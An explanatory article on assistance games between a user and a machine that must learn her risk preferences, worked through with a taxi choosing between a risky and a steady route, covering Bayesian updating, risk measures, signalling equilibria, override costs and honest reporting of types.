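# Games between a user and a machine that must learn her preferences: shared goals, hidden information and different attitudes to risk

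## What is a game between a user and a machine that has to learn what she wants?

A self-driving taxi picks up a passenger it has never carried before. There are two routes to her destination: one is quicker on average but sometimes jams badly, and the other is a little slower but takes roughly the same time every day. The taxi has good statistics on both roads but no information about how much this passenger minds an uncertain arrival time, and the right route depends on that.

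Researchers in AI, robotics and economics model situations like this as games. In the technical sense, a game is any situation in which several parties act and the result for each depends on what all of them do, so each has a reason to work out how the others will respond. The parties need not be rivals. Here the players are the user and a machine whose only purpose is to serve her. She knows what she wants, but the machine can learn this only from what she does, and what she should do depends on how the machine will interpret it.

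Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems*, developed the taxi example and a second one from finance, in which a program manages a client's investments. The client can reverse any of the program's trades by buying and selling manually, and each reversal is evidence about how much risk she will accept for a given return.

### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

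Each player has a set of actions. The taxi can take either road, and the passenger can sit quietly or tell it to go the other way. The user's private information about her preferences is her *type*, written θ. In the taxi example, θ is a single number that measures how strongly the passenger dislikes uncertain costs.

The economist John Harsanyi introduced the idea of types in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). According to Econlib's biography of Harsanyi, John Nash's work of the early 1950s had focused on players who knew one another's preferences. Harsanyi wanted to drop that assumption. In his construction, chance assigns each player a type at the start, and each player sees only her own type and reasons from probabilities about the others' types. A player who does not know what the others want then faces an ordinary problem of hidden information,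 like a card player who cannot see the other hands.

The machine's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the user's possible types. Its belief before it observes anything is the *prior*, which for a taxi might come from the manufacturer's data on earlier passengers. A *strategy* is a complete rule for choosing actions. The user's strategy covers every type she might have been, even though she is only one of them, because the machine cannot interpret her action without some estimate of what a passenger of a different type would have done.

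A small example with invented numbers shows how the belief changes. Suppose that 70% of passengers are tolerant of uncertainty and 30% are averse to it. On an earlier ride this passenger chose the route herself and took the steady one. Tolerant passengers do that 20% of the time (perhaps they like the view) and averse passengers 90% of the time. Among 100 passengers there are 70 tolerant ones, of whom 14 take the steady route, and 30 averse ones, of whom 27 take it. So 27 of the 41 people who take the steady route are averse, and the machine's belief that she is averse should rise from 30% to about 66%. This is Bayes' rule:

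$$P(\text{averse} \mid \text{steady}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.66$$

Had she taken the other road, the same calculation would have cut the belief to about 5%.

The 20% and 90% in this calculation describe the passengers' strategy, which can change. If tolerant passengers also took the steady route 90% of the time, the machine would learn nothing from the same observation, and its belief would stay at 30%. The machine therefore has to assume a strategy for the user before it can form a belief, but she can only choose her strategy by predicting how the machine will act on that belief.

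A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a way of closing this circle. It consists of a strategy for each player and a belief, such that:

- no type of user can do better by changing her strategy alone;
- the machine cannot do better by changing its strategy alone, given its belief;
- the belief follows from the prior and the user's strategy by Bayes' rule.

The last condition does not settle what the machine should believe if the user does something that no type would ever do under the assumed strategy. Applying Bayes' rule would then mean dividing by zero, so game theorists have to add further assumptions.

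### Putting one number on an uncertain cost

A *risk-neutral* person compares uncertain costs only by their averages. A *risk-averse* person gives extra weight to the bad outcomes, so she will accept a higher average cost to reduce her exposure to them. Researchers model these attitudes with a *risk measure*, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number (lower is better). In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) illustrate this number by imagining an agency that licenses robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover whatever the robot's operation may cost. The number is the size of the deposit.

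Suppose a route's time, fuel and tolls, combined in some common unit, total 20 on 80% of days and 70 on the other 20%. Four risk measures each assign the route a different value.

The *expected cost* is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30. This is the risk-neutral measure.

The second measure is *the mean plus θ times the variance*. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here the cost is 10 below the mean on 80% of days and 40 above it on the other 20%, so the variance is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1600 = 400. A passenger with θ = 0.05 rates the route at 30 + 0.05 × 400 = 50. Variance is in squared units, so the size of θ depends on the unit of cost. A θ of 0.01 for costs in dollars becomes 0.0001 for the same costs in cents.

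*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over some worst fraction of outcomes. Among the worst 40% of days, half are jammed days at 70 and half are ordinary days at 20, so the CVaR is 45. CVaR equals the expected cost when the fraction is 100%, and in this example it equals the cost of a jammed day when the fraction is 20% or less.

The *worst case* is 70, whatever the probabilities.

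The two extremes are hard to defend for most purposes. Majumdar and Pavone point out that few passengers would be reassured to hear that a car does not crash on average, and that a car designed only around the worst case would never leave the garage. The choice between the two middle measures is less clear. Variance penalises the whole spread, including better-than-expected outcomes, while CVaR measures only the bad tail. In manufacturing and process control, according to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), practitioners who want a single interpretable parameter still prefer the mean-variance form because it corresponds directly to what engineers mean by process variability. In banking, however, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, adopted CVaR for market risk in 2014.

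Mean-variance can also lead to plainly bad choices. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers for a robot under four equally likely disturbances. The first costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The second costs more under the first disturbance and the same under the others, so nobody should want it. With θ = 1, however, the first scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375, so a robot that minimises this measure picks the second. Raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces the variance by more than it increases the mean. A risk measure is *monotone* if, whenever one cost is no higher than another in every outcome, its score is no higher either. Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case are all monotone.

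*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that when the machine must learn the costs from experience, no finite number of samples can guarantee a good estimate of the worst case across all problems. A disaster that happens once in a million trips will usually be missing from a record of a thousand, yet it alone determines the worst case. CVaR and mean-variance do not have this problem, though CVaR needs more data as the tail gets thinner.

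### The fork

The running example has a taxi, a passenger and two routes. The numbers come from Capponi and colleagues, who draw a network of eight junctions and give the mean and variance of the cost of each stretch of road. The best path for a risk-tolerant passenger has a total mean cost of 30 and a variance of 400, while the best path for a risk-averse one has a mean of 35 and a variance of 100. The example keeps these totals but reduces the map to a single fork, where the taxi chooses between a RISKY route and a SAFE one.

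The passenger is one of two types, and she rates a route by its mean cost plus θ times its variance. A tolerant passenger has θ = 0.01 and an averse one has θ = 0.05. The cost distribution used above (20 on most days, 70 on the rest) has exactly the mean and variance of the RISKY route. A SAFE route that costs 30 on 80% of days and 55 on the others likewise has a mean of 35 and a variance of 100. With these illustrative distributions all the measures can be put side by side:

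| Measure | RISKY | SAFE | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 30 | 35 | RISKY |
| Mean + 0.01 × variance (tolerant passenger) | 34 | 36 | RISKY |
| Mean + 0.05 × variance (averse passenger) | 50 | 40 | SAFE |
| CVaR, worst 40% of days | 45 | 42.5 | SAFE |
| Worst case | 70 | 55 | SAFE |

A tolerant passenger on the SAFE route loses 2 compared with her preferred route, while an averse passenger on the RISKY route loses 10.

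The preference switches where 30 + 400θ = 35 + 100θ, at θ = 1/60, or about 0.017. A user with a lower θ prefers RISKY, and one with a higher θ prefers SAFE. Neither route is better on every kind of day, so the defect of mean-variance does not affect this example.

The switching point also limits what the machine can learn from a choice. If a passenger always picks the route she rates better, choosing SAFE shows only that her θ is above 1/60. That is enough in the example, because there are only two types, one on each side of the switching point. With a continuous range of types, the machine could not tell a mildly averse passenger from an extremely averse one if both chose SAFE.

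The taxi knows the two means, the two variances and the prior, but not θ. If the passenger stays silent, the taxi chooses the route, called the *default*. She can instead *override* the default and send the taxi down the other road, but the trouble of intervening lowers her payoff by a fixed amount. The strategic part of the problem is whether she should override and what the taxi should conclude if she does not.

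### Where the idea came from

The starting point was *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives numerical rewards and learns behaviour that earns more of them. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the reverse problem: given someone's behaviour, find the rewards she is acting on. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three algorithms for it and found a difficulty that remains in the field, which is that many different reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list among the earliest applications predicting taxi routes and learning to control a helicopter from an expert operator's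 flights. In these applications the machine observed or imitated. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, had the machine help the user while she was still working. Their assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not her goal, and it chooses actions to maximise her total reward. In one of their tests, the goal was the folder in which a computer user wanted to open or save a file, and the assistant offered shortcuts to its best guesses. The user in this model may act well or badly, but she follows a fixed rule that depends on her goal and the current state, and never acts in order to tell the assistant something.

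Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), made the user a player in the game. They saw two flaws in having a robot infer a person's rewards and then act on them. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot might adopt her rewards as its own. A robot that watches someone make her morning coffee should learn to get coffee for her, not for itself. The second is that efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes coffee quickly doesn't show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. If she knows that the robot is learning from her, she has a reason to act differently, but a model that assumes a fixed rule for her behaviour can't account for this. In CIRL, both players have the same reward and choose their own strategies. Later work mostly calls this an *assistance game*.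 Capponi and colleagues then added both players' attitudes to risk. Their user may be averse to *outcome risk*, which is uncertainty about how good or bad an action's result will be, whatever the user's type. Their machine may be averse to *user risk*, which is its uncertainty about the type of user it is serving. If both are risk-neutral, the model reduces to CIRL.

### What exactly is an assistance game?

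In the 2016 definition, with the names adapted to user and machine, an assistance game consists of:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the user and a set of actions for the machine;
- a rule T giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible types, and a reward function R(s, a<sup>U</sup>, a<sup>M</sup>; θ) that depends on the state, the two actions and the type;
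- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and the type, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Chance draws the starting state and θ from P₀. The user observes θ and the machine does not. At every step both see the state, both act, and both see what the other did. They share a single objective, the expected discounted sum of rewards:

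$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^{U}_t, a^{M}_t; \theta)\right]$$

A pair of strategies that maximizes this sum is an *optimal pair*. It is also an equilibrium, because any change that helped one player would raise the shared total, which is already at its maximum.

The machine collects the reward but cannot see it, so it has no direct measure of the user's satisfaction. Its strategy may depend only on past states and actions. If it could see the reward, it could often work out θ at once, and the problem would disappear.

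Other details vary between papers. In the 2016 version, the players act at the same time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lets the user move first at each step, so that the machine can update its belief before it responds. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that both players see the whole state of the world. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses what is probably the most compact version and repeats it over many rounds. In each round the user sees θ and acts, the machine sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The value of θ can change from round to round. The machine sees the reward afterwards, so it learns how well its response worked but not how any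 other response would have done.

The fork fits the definition if the reward is the negative of the passenger's rating of the route, minus the cost of any override, and if the machine averages over the types of passenger it might be serving. This works because the taxi makes only one choice. On a longer trip with many turnings, the variance of the total cost generally can't be split into separate amounts for each street, since a jam on one road often means a jam on the next. The shared objective above is a sum of such amounts, so a passenger who cares about the variance of her whole journey needs the risk-sensitive model.

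## If both want the same thing, why is there a strategic problem?

A passenger whose taxi shares her goal has no reason to mislead it, and the taxi has no reason to work against her, so neither needs to bluff, threaten or bargain hard. Two difficulties remain. Only she knows her type, so the taxi has to infer it from whatever she does, including doing nothing. She also judges the taxi's behaviour by her actual type, while the taxi has to choose its behaviour by considering every type she might be.

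### Teams

Economists studied the first difficulty long before anyone wrote about assistance games, and Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out a theory of it in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and common beliefs who control different things and may act on different information. A sales manager who knows the orders and a factory manager who knows the stock form a team if both care only about the company's profit. Radner places the theory between the study of individual decisions and the theory of games.

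Team theorists usually imagine a central authority that decides in advance how each member should respond to whatever she might observe. In *Incentive-Based Decentralization*, Pratt and Zeckhauser describe how the centre assesses what information the members will observe, then specifies which messages each should send and how each should act to maximize the joint payoff. Nobody has to pay or police the members to comply. Groves explains in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) that the standard team problem has no incentive problem because the members' interests don't conflict.

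This works if everyone has read the same instructions, but a taxi and a passenger who meet for the first time may have none.

### One button, three equilibria

Suppose the taxi has a single unlabelled button. The passenger can press it before the trip, but the trouble of doing so lowers her payoff by 1. The taxi then picks a road. Nine passengers in ten are tolerant. As before, the wrong road lowers a tolerant passenger's payoff by 2 and an averse passenger's by 10.

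One possible convention is that pressing the button means SAFE and not pressing it means RISKY. Risk-averse passengers press it, because pressing loses them 1 but avoids a loss of 10, and every passenger gets the road she prefers. The average loss per passenger is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The opposite convention is also stable. If the button means RISKY and silence means SAFE, tolerant passengers press it because they lose 1 by pressing but avoid a loss of 2. Everyone again gets the right road, but nine in ten passengers now have to press, so the average loss is 0.9. The taxi can't fix this alone. If it switched to the first convention while the passengers kept to the second, tolerant passengers would lose 1 by pressing and be taken down the wrong road, averse passengers would stay silent and be taken down RISKY, and the average loss would rise to 3.7.

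In a third equilibrium nobody presses, and the taxi always takes RISKY. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the taxi should believe after a press that no type would make, so suppose it treats a press as an accident unrelated to the passenger's type. It then takes RISKY even after a press, so an averse passenger has no reason to press. She loses 10 every time, and the average loss is 1.

The players' interests are identical throughout, yet the third equilibrium costs ten times as much as the first. The central authority in team theory would choose the first, and the manufacturer could bring it about by printing "steady route" on the button.

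Like a labelled button, an override changes the road whatever the taxi believes. That removes the third equilibrium, because an averse passenger on RISKY would override, losing 1 to avoid losing 10. The second equilibrium survives if both players act simultaneously, as they do in the 2016 definition of an assistance game. Tolerant passengers keep sending the instruction "RISKY", averse ones keep saying nothing, and if the taxi alone changed its default, it would only hurt the averse ones. If the taxi shows its route before the passenger responds, it can leave the second equilibrium by itself. It announces RISKY, tolerant passengers see that they need do nothing, and averse ones override. Capponi and colleagues use this order of play, in which the passenger watches the car move and then decides whether to intervene.

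### How easily do players get stuck?

The philosopher David Lewis described the purest case of this problem in *Convention* (1969). In a Lewis signalling game, chance picks one of N states of the world. A sender sees the state and picks one of N signals, and a receiver sees the signal and picks one of N acts. Exactly one act is right for each state. Both players get 1 if the receiver picks the right act and 0 otherwise. The signals have no meaning of their own and don't directly affect the payoffs.

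With three states there are six *signalling systems*, pairs of strategies that always lead to the right act. They differ only in which signal stands for which state, and all six are equally good, which is why Lewis treated the meaning of a signal as a matter of convention. In some other equilibria, the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, so with three equally likely states the receiver is right a third of the time. *Partial pooling* falls between these two cases. The sender might use signal 1 for states 1 and 2 and the other two signals for state 3. The receiver then always gets state 3 right but has to guess between states 1 and 2, for an average payoff of 2/3.

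Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, asked which of these equilibria a population would reach by blind adjustment. They simulated senders and receivers whose strategies become more common when they earn more than average. With two equally likely states, every run ended in a signalling system. With three, about 4.7% of starting points led to partial pooling, and mathematical analysis confirms that these populations settle there rather than just moving very slowly. The result is sensitive to mutation, however. In the two-state game, the uninformative equilibria form a large connected set, but a mutation rate of 1% shrinks it to a single unstable point.

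The problem is worse when some states are more likely than others. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms gives an example in which nearly all senders ignore the state. A receiver who always bets on the more common state is right more than half the time, while one who acts on the signals is right only half the time, so acting on signals never spreads. The more unequal the probabilities of the states, the more often a population ends up with signals that carry no information.

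The percentages come from populations that copy success without thinking, so they don't carry over to a passenger who can read a label, but the mechanism might. If nine passengers in ten want the same road, a taxi that always takes it is right 90% of the time and gains little by learning to interpret passengers' signals. The passengers, in turn, gain nothing by sending signals that the taxi ignores.

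Signals in a Lewis game only convey information. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat communication games as a special class of assistance games. In assistance games in general, an action also earns reward directly. A passenger's override, for example, changes the road taken and also reveals something about her. The most informative action is sometimes not the most useful one.

### Judging before and after the type is known

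The other difficulty comes from when each player makes her judgement. Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if it comes before anyone has learned her type, and *interim* if the person making it knows her own type but not the other players'. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compared six meanings of "efficient" for groups with private information. These differ in when welfare is assessed and in whether they allow for people revealing only what suits them. One of their examples is a rule that is efficient even with that allowance, but that the people subject to it might unanimously reject.

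Myerson (2007) gives a simpler example in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. A seller owns an object that is worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only his or her own. A mediator asks both for their values and then proposes a price or no trade. Under one scheme, a seller who values the object at $80 never makes a profit and one who values it at $0 expects a profit of $33.33, so a seller who does not yet know his value expects $16.67. Under another scheme, the $80 seller expects $5 and the $0 seller expects $25, which average $15. The seller should therefore prefer the first scheme before he learns his value, but he prefers the second once he knows that the object is worth $80 to him.

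Those two are rivals over the price, but the gap between ex ante and interim judgement doesn't depend on rivalry. Suppose that overrides are impossible and 70% of passengers are tolerant. Averaged over passengers, RISKY rates 0.7 × 34 + 0.3 × 50 = 38.8 and SAFE rates 0.7 × 36 + 0.3 × 40 = 37.2, so the taxi takes SAFE. A tolerant passenger knows that SAFE is 2 worse for her than RISKY. The taxi has no goal of its own and chose the best road for a passenger of unknown type, but she knows her type.

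For a passenger, Harsanyi's chance draw of types is only a modelling device. She never experienced a time before the draw, so she may reasonably dismiss an argument about what she would have wanted then. The manufacturer of a taxi fleet, however, does in effect face such a draw every time someone hails a taxi.

The gap causes less trouble than one might expect when the machine is risk-neutral, which here means that its score is a weighted average of the ratings of the types of user it might be serving. If one type can improve her own result by acting differently while the machine's strategy stays fixed, the machine's score improves too. The user and the machine can still disagree about the machine's own choice, which in the taxi example is the default.

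### Solving the fork

In the fork example, let p be the probability that the passenger is tolerant and q the utility lost from an override. The taxi announces its default, the passenger overrides it or stays silent, and the trip takes place.

Without overrides, a risk-neutral taxi takes RISKY if

$$34p + 50(1-p) < 36p + 40(1-p),$$

which simplifies to p > 5/6, or about 83%. The threshold is this high because a wrong guess costs an averse passenger five times as much as a tolerant one.

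Now let her override. On a RISKY default only an averse passenger wants to, and it is worth her while if q is below 10. On a SAFE default only a tolerant passenger wants to, and it is worth her while if q is below 2. Whoever is on the wrong road therefore loses either q or the cost of putting up with it, whichever is smaller. The average losses are

$$L_{\text{RISKY}} = (1-p)\,\min(q, 10), \qquad L_{\text{SAFE}} = p\,\min(q, 2).$$

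Comparing them gives three cases.

| Cost of an override | Silence on a RISKY default | Silence on a SAFE default | RISKY is the better default if |
|---|---|---|---|
| q below 2 | She is tolerant | She is averse | p > 1/2 |
| q from 2 to 10 | She is tolerant | No information | p > q/(q + 2) |
| q above 10 | No information | No information | p > 5/6 |

(The formulas agree where the cases meet: q/(q + 2) is 1/2 at q = 2 and 5/6 at q = 10.)

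When q is below 2, any passenger who would get the wrong road overrides the taxi, so everyone ends up on the right road whichever default it uses. The taxi should then choose the road that the majority wants, because this minimizes the number of people who have to override. Averse passengers still care five times as much, but this no longer affects the choice because they can override a RISKY default. When q is between 2 and 10, only averse passengers override. Each tolerant passenger then loses 2 under a SAFE default, while each averse passenger loses q under a RISKY one, so the case for SAFE gets stronger as q rises. Above 10 nobody overrides, and the best default is the same as if overrides did not exist.

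Suppose again that p = 0.7. Without overrides, the taxi should choose SAFE. With q = 1, it should choose RISKY, because its average loss is 0.3, compared with 0.7 for SAFE. The taxi's belief about the passenger is the same in both cases, but the best default changes because passengers who get the wrong default can now say so, and RISKY is wrong for fewer of them.

In Capponi and colleagues' illustration, the unattended car chooses the path that is best for the average value of θ. Mean-variance ratings are linear in θ, so this is the same as averaging the ratings, and it gives the 5/6 threshold in the fork. The rule is right for a passenger who can't or won't intervene, but for a passenger who can intervene with little effort, it picks the wrong default whenever p lies between 1/2 and 5/6. Their passenger also sends a direction at the deciding junction whatever her type. One of the two directions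 is redundant, because a passenger who agrees with the default can send nothing and avoid q.

Silence is weaker evidence of a passenger's preferences when some passengers aren't paying attention. Suppose one passenger in ten is asleep and never overrides anything. With p = 0.7, q = 1 and a RISKY default, the silent passengers are all the tolerant ones (70% of the total) and the averse ones who are asleep (3%). The taxi's belief that a silent passenger is tolerant should therefore rise to about 96% instead of 100%. The average loss on RISKY goes up from 0.3 to 0.57, because a sleeping averse passenger loses the full 10, while the loss on SAFE rises only from 0.7 to 0.77. If one passenger in five is asleep, both defaults have an average loss of 0.84. A default that relies on people to object should probably be tested on people who aren't paying attention.

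### A machine that plans for the worst type

A machine need not average over types. Suppose the manufacturer cares only about its worst-served passenger, so that the taxi minimises the highest cost that any type would pay. Let p = 0.9 and q = 1:

| Default | Tolerant passenger pays | Averse passenger pays | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISKY | 34 | 40 + 1 = 41 | 34.7 | 41 |
| SAFE | 34 + 1 = 35 | 40 | 35.5 | 40 |

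A risk-neutral taxi would default to RISKY, but the worst-case taxi defaults to SAFE, which raises a tolerant passenger's cost from 34 to 35. Nine in ten passengers are tolerant, and they all have to override the default so that the tenth doesn't have to. The taxi would still default to SAFE if 999 passengers in 1,000 were tolerant, because a worst-case rule doesn't depend on how likely each type is.

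The disagreement is sharper here than with a risk-neutral taxi, which weighted the tolerant passenger's rating by how common such passengers are. This taxi gives her rating no weight, because the averse passenger is worse off under either default.

That comes partly from comparing ratings across people. Averse passengers give every road a higher (worse) rating, so a taxi that goes by the highest rating will always focus on them. If the manufacturer instead measured each passenger's loss against her own best road, the largest loss would be 1 under either default, and the taxi would have no basis for choosing between them. The instruction "protect the worst-off user" is therefore incomplete until someone decides what "worst-off" is measured against.

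Capponi and colleagues attribute the strategic behaviour in their model to both hidden information and the two players' different sensitivities to risk, and they note that the game becomes cooperative once the machine knows the user's type. The fork shows how the two causes are connected. If only one type remains possible, the average over types, the value for the worst type and the passenger's own value are all the same, so the machine's attitude to user risk matters only while it is uncertain about the user.

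### More than one trip

Suppose the same passenger will take n trips and the taxi remembers what she does. A tolerant passenger who faces a SAFE default can override it on the first trip. The taxi learns her type and takes RISKY from then on. She gains 2 on each of the n trips and loses q once, so the override is worth making if q is under 2n. For an averse passenger facing a RISKY default, the limit is 10n. Either passenger should override on the first trip or not at all, because waiting reduces the number of trips that benefit.

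The thresholds for the default change with the number of trips, n, in the same way. RISKY is the better starting default if p > 1/2 when q is up to 2n, if p > q/(q + 2n) when q is between 2n and 10n, and if p > 5/6 when q is above 10n. With q = 6, a tolerant passenger on a single trip would put up with SAFE, and the threshold is 0.75. Over five trips she would speak, and the threshold falls to 0.5. Because the machine remembers an override and applies it to later trips, she has more reason to speak, which makes her silence more informative.

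The passenger has to know that the taxi remembers her earlier choices. Suppose p = 0.4, so that a SAFE default is correct, and q = 6 and n = 5 as before. A tolerant passenger who thinks each trip starts afresh compares the 6 she would lose by overriding with the 2 she loses by accepting SAFE once, and says nothing. A taxi that assumes she understands the arrangement takes her silence as proof that she is averse, and each further silent trip seems to confirm it. It gives her SAFE on all five trips, so she loses 10, when a single override would have limited her loss to 6. Both players reason correctly, but from different beliefs about the game.

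The same reasoning applies to the junctions of a single journey. In the illustration by Capponi and colleagues, the passenger intervenes once, at the first junction where the two types want different roads. This reveals her θ, so the car needs no further help.

### What if she could just say so?

Most of these complications arise because overriding the machine involves a loss. Suppose instead that the user can state her type without loss before anything else happens, and that the machine then does whatever is best for that type. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no type can do better in any other arrangement.

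To prove it, let C(a, θ) be the cost to a user of type θ, by her own rating, when the machine follows plan a. Let a\*(θ) be a plan that makes this cost as small as possible. If a user of type θ claims to be some other type θ′, the machine follows a\*(θ′), and by the definition of a\*

$$C(a^*(\theta'), \theta) \ge C(a^*(\theta), \theta).$$

So a false report can't help her. If users are honest, a machine that hears θ should be certain that her type is θ. With only one type possible, a\*(θ) is the best action both for a machine that averages over types and for one that considers the worst type, so the machine has no reason to deviate either. No plan of the machine could give her a cost lower than C(a\*(θ), θ), so no other default, button or scheme of overrides can improve on this result.

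If the passenger in the fork can tell the machine her risk parameter in the first period, the cost is 34 if she is tolerant and 40 if she is averse, whatever the value of p or the machine's attitude to user risk. Capponi and colleagues use this setup as the benchmark for measuring a strategy's regret in their simulations.

The proof relies on the machine rating outcomes exactly as she does. If it had its own dislike of uncertain journeys, a\*(θ) would no longer be the plan it preferred, and she might gain by exaggerating. Myerson's traders have diverging interests of this kind. Suppose the mediator sets the price halfway between the two reported values whenever the buyer's is higher. If the buyer is honest, a seller to whom the object is worth nothing expects a profit of $30 by admitting it and $45 by claiming that it is worth $80, so honesty is not an equilibrium. The mediator can restore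 honesty with a different scheme, but even the best honest scheme misses a worthwhile trade one time in twelve. By a theorem called the *revelation principle*, no dishonest equilibrium of any other scheme would miss fewer. A user and a machine with the same goal avoid this loss. *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2009) makes the same point about committees, observing that without a conflict of interest it is easy to design a procedure in which members report honestly and the group uses their information efficiently.

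Honesty is still only one of the equilibria. If the taxi ignores what passengers tell it, they may as well talk at random, and if they talk at random, the taxi is right to ignore what they say. A shared language makes this outcome unlikely, but two learning programs that start without one could well end up there.

Limits on what people can say can create a strategic problem even when speaking takes no effort. Suppose three jurors all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and think both mistakes equally bad. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, each juror has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and a conviction needs all three votes. If one juror's clue suggests innocence, her vote matters only when the other two vote to convict. If they are voting according to their clues, two of the three clues then point to guilt, and the defendant is guilty with probability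 70%. She should therefore vote to convict, against her own evidence. The jurors have a reason to vote dishonestly despite sharing a goal, because a single vote can't convey what they know. If they could talk first, they would pool their clues.

A good equilibrium still exists in such cases, though the jurors have to find it. McLennan (2014), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, shows that if honest voting would make a group with common preferences do better on average than any single member, some equilibrium would too. This is because the best joint strategy is an equilibrium, as in an assistance game, and is at least as good as honest voting.

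Pratt and Zeckhauser make the same qualification about teams in general. Members with fully shared interests cooperate automatically, but only within the limits and costs of communication. These limits matter little to the passenger at the fork, because she can name a road in one word. On a map with many junctions, she would have to either name every turn, which is the work she hired the taxi to do, or state her θ, a number very few passengers could give.

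## How is the game modelled when user and machine treat risk differently?

Capponi and colleagues propose a game that lasts for a fixed number of periods, T. Each step has the same costs whoever the user is, and θ describes only how she judges the total, whereas in an assistance game θ is part of the reward at every step.

### The model

The game consists of:

- a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for the probability of each next state, as in an assistance game;
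- a cost function c(s, a<sup>U</sup>, a<sup>M</sup>), which returns a list of N numbers, such as minutes, fuel and tolls;
- a set Θ of possible types, and a prior π₁ over them that both players know;
- a risk measure ρ<sup>U</sup><sub>θ</sub> for each type of user, which she applies to her total cost;
- a risk measure ρ<sup>M</sup> for the machine, which it applies to its uncertainty about her type.

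The total cost C is the sum of the costs over the T periods. If the user has a mean-variance risk measure, θ can contain a separate pair of weights for each kind of cost. For example, a passenger might strongly dislike an uncertain arrival time but hardly mind an uncertain toll. In the fork example there is only one kind of cost, and θ is a single number.

Both players see the states and each other's actions. The machine chooses its action based on the current state and its belief, while the user chooses hers based on the state, the machine's belief and her type. She has to keep track of the machine's belief because the machine's next action depends on it. She can do this because she knows the prior and sees everything the machine sees.

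After each of her actions $a$, the machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_t(\theta)\,\sigma^U(a \mid s_t, \pi_t, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_t(\theta')\,\sigma^U(a \mid s_t, \pi_t, \theta')}$$

Here σ<sup>U</sup> is the user's strategy, which gives the probability that each type would have taken the action.

A *risk-sensitive Bayesian equilibrium* is a pair of strategies and a sequence of beliefs that follow this rule and satisfy two inequalities. For every type θ and every alternative strategy σ̃<sup>U</sup>,

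$$\rho^U_\theta(C \mid \sigma^U, \sigma^M) \le \rho^U_\theta(C \mid \tilde\sigma^U, \sigma^M),$$

and for every alternative strategy σ̃<sup>M</sup>,

$$\rho^M\big(\rho^U_\theta(C \mid \sigma^U, \sigma^M)\big) \le \rho^M\big(\rho^U_\theta(C \mid \sigma^U, \tilde\sigma^M)\big).$$

The second inequality is easiest to read from the inside out. Under a given pair of strategies, each type of user assigns her journey a score. The machine doesn't know which type it has, so ρ<sup>M</sup> turns the possible scores and their prior probabilities into one number. Outcome risk enters through the inner measure and user risk through the outer one, so the machine has no attitude of its own to outcome risks such as traffic jams.

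If both measures are expectations, as in CIRL, the machine has something to learn only if there are at least two kinds of cost. Passengers who care only about the expected value of a single cost all rank the routes the same way, but passengers who care about both minutes and dollars can disagree about how many dollars a minute is worth.

### What the machine's measure means for service

The choice of ρ<sup>M</sup> determines which users the machine serves well. Capponi and colleagues give two cases. With an expectation the machine serves the average type, and with *value at risk* it aims to give good service to a chosen share of types. Value at risk at 90% is the lowest figure that at least 90% of users stay within. Suppose that nine passengers in ten at the fork are tolerant and that nobody can override the taxi:

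| Machine's measure over passengers | RISKY | SAFE | Taxi takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 35.6 | 36.4 | RISKY |
| Value at risk, 90% | 34 | 36 | RISKY |
| CVaR, worst-served 20% | 42 | 38 | SAFE |
| Worst case | 50 | 40 | SAFE |

The value-at-risk machine gives no weight to the averse tenth. If the tolerant share falls from 90% to 89%, its score for RISKY rises from 34 to 50 and it switches to SAFE. A manufacturer that promises good service to 90% of its customers therefore has a reason to know precisely how many are averse, but it probably doesn't know.

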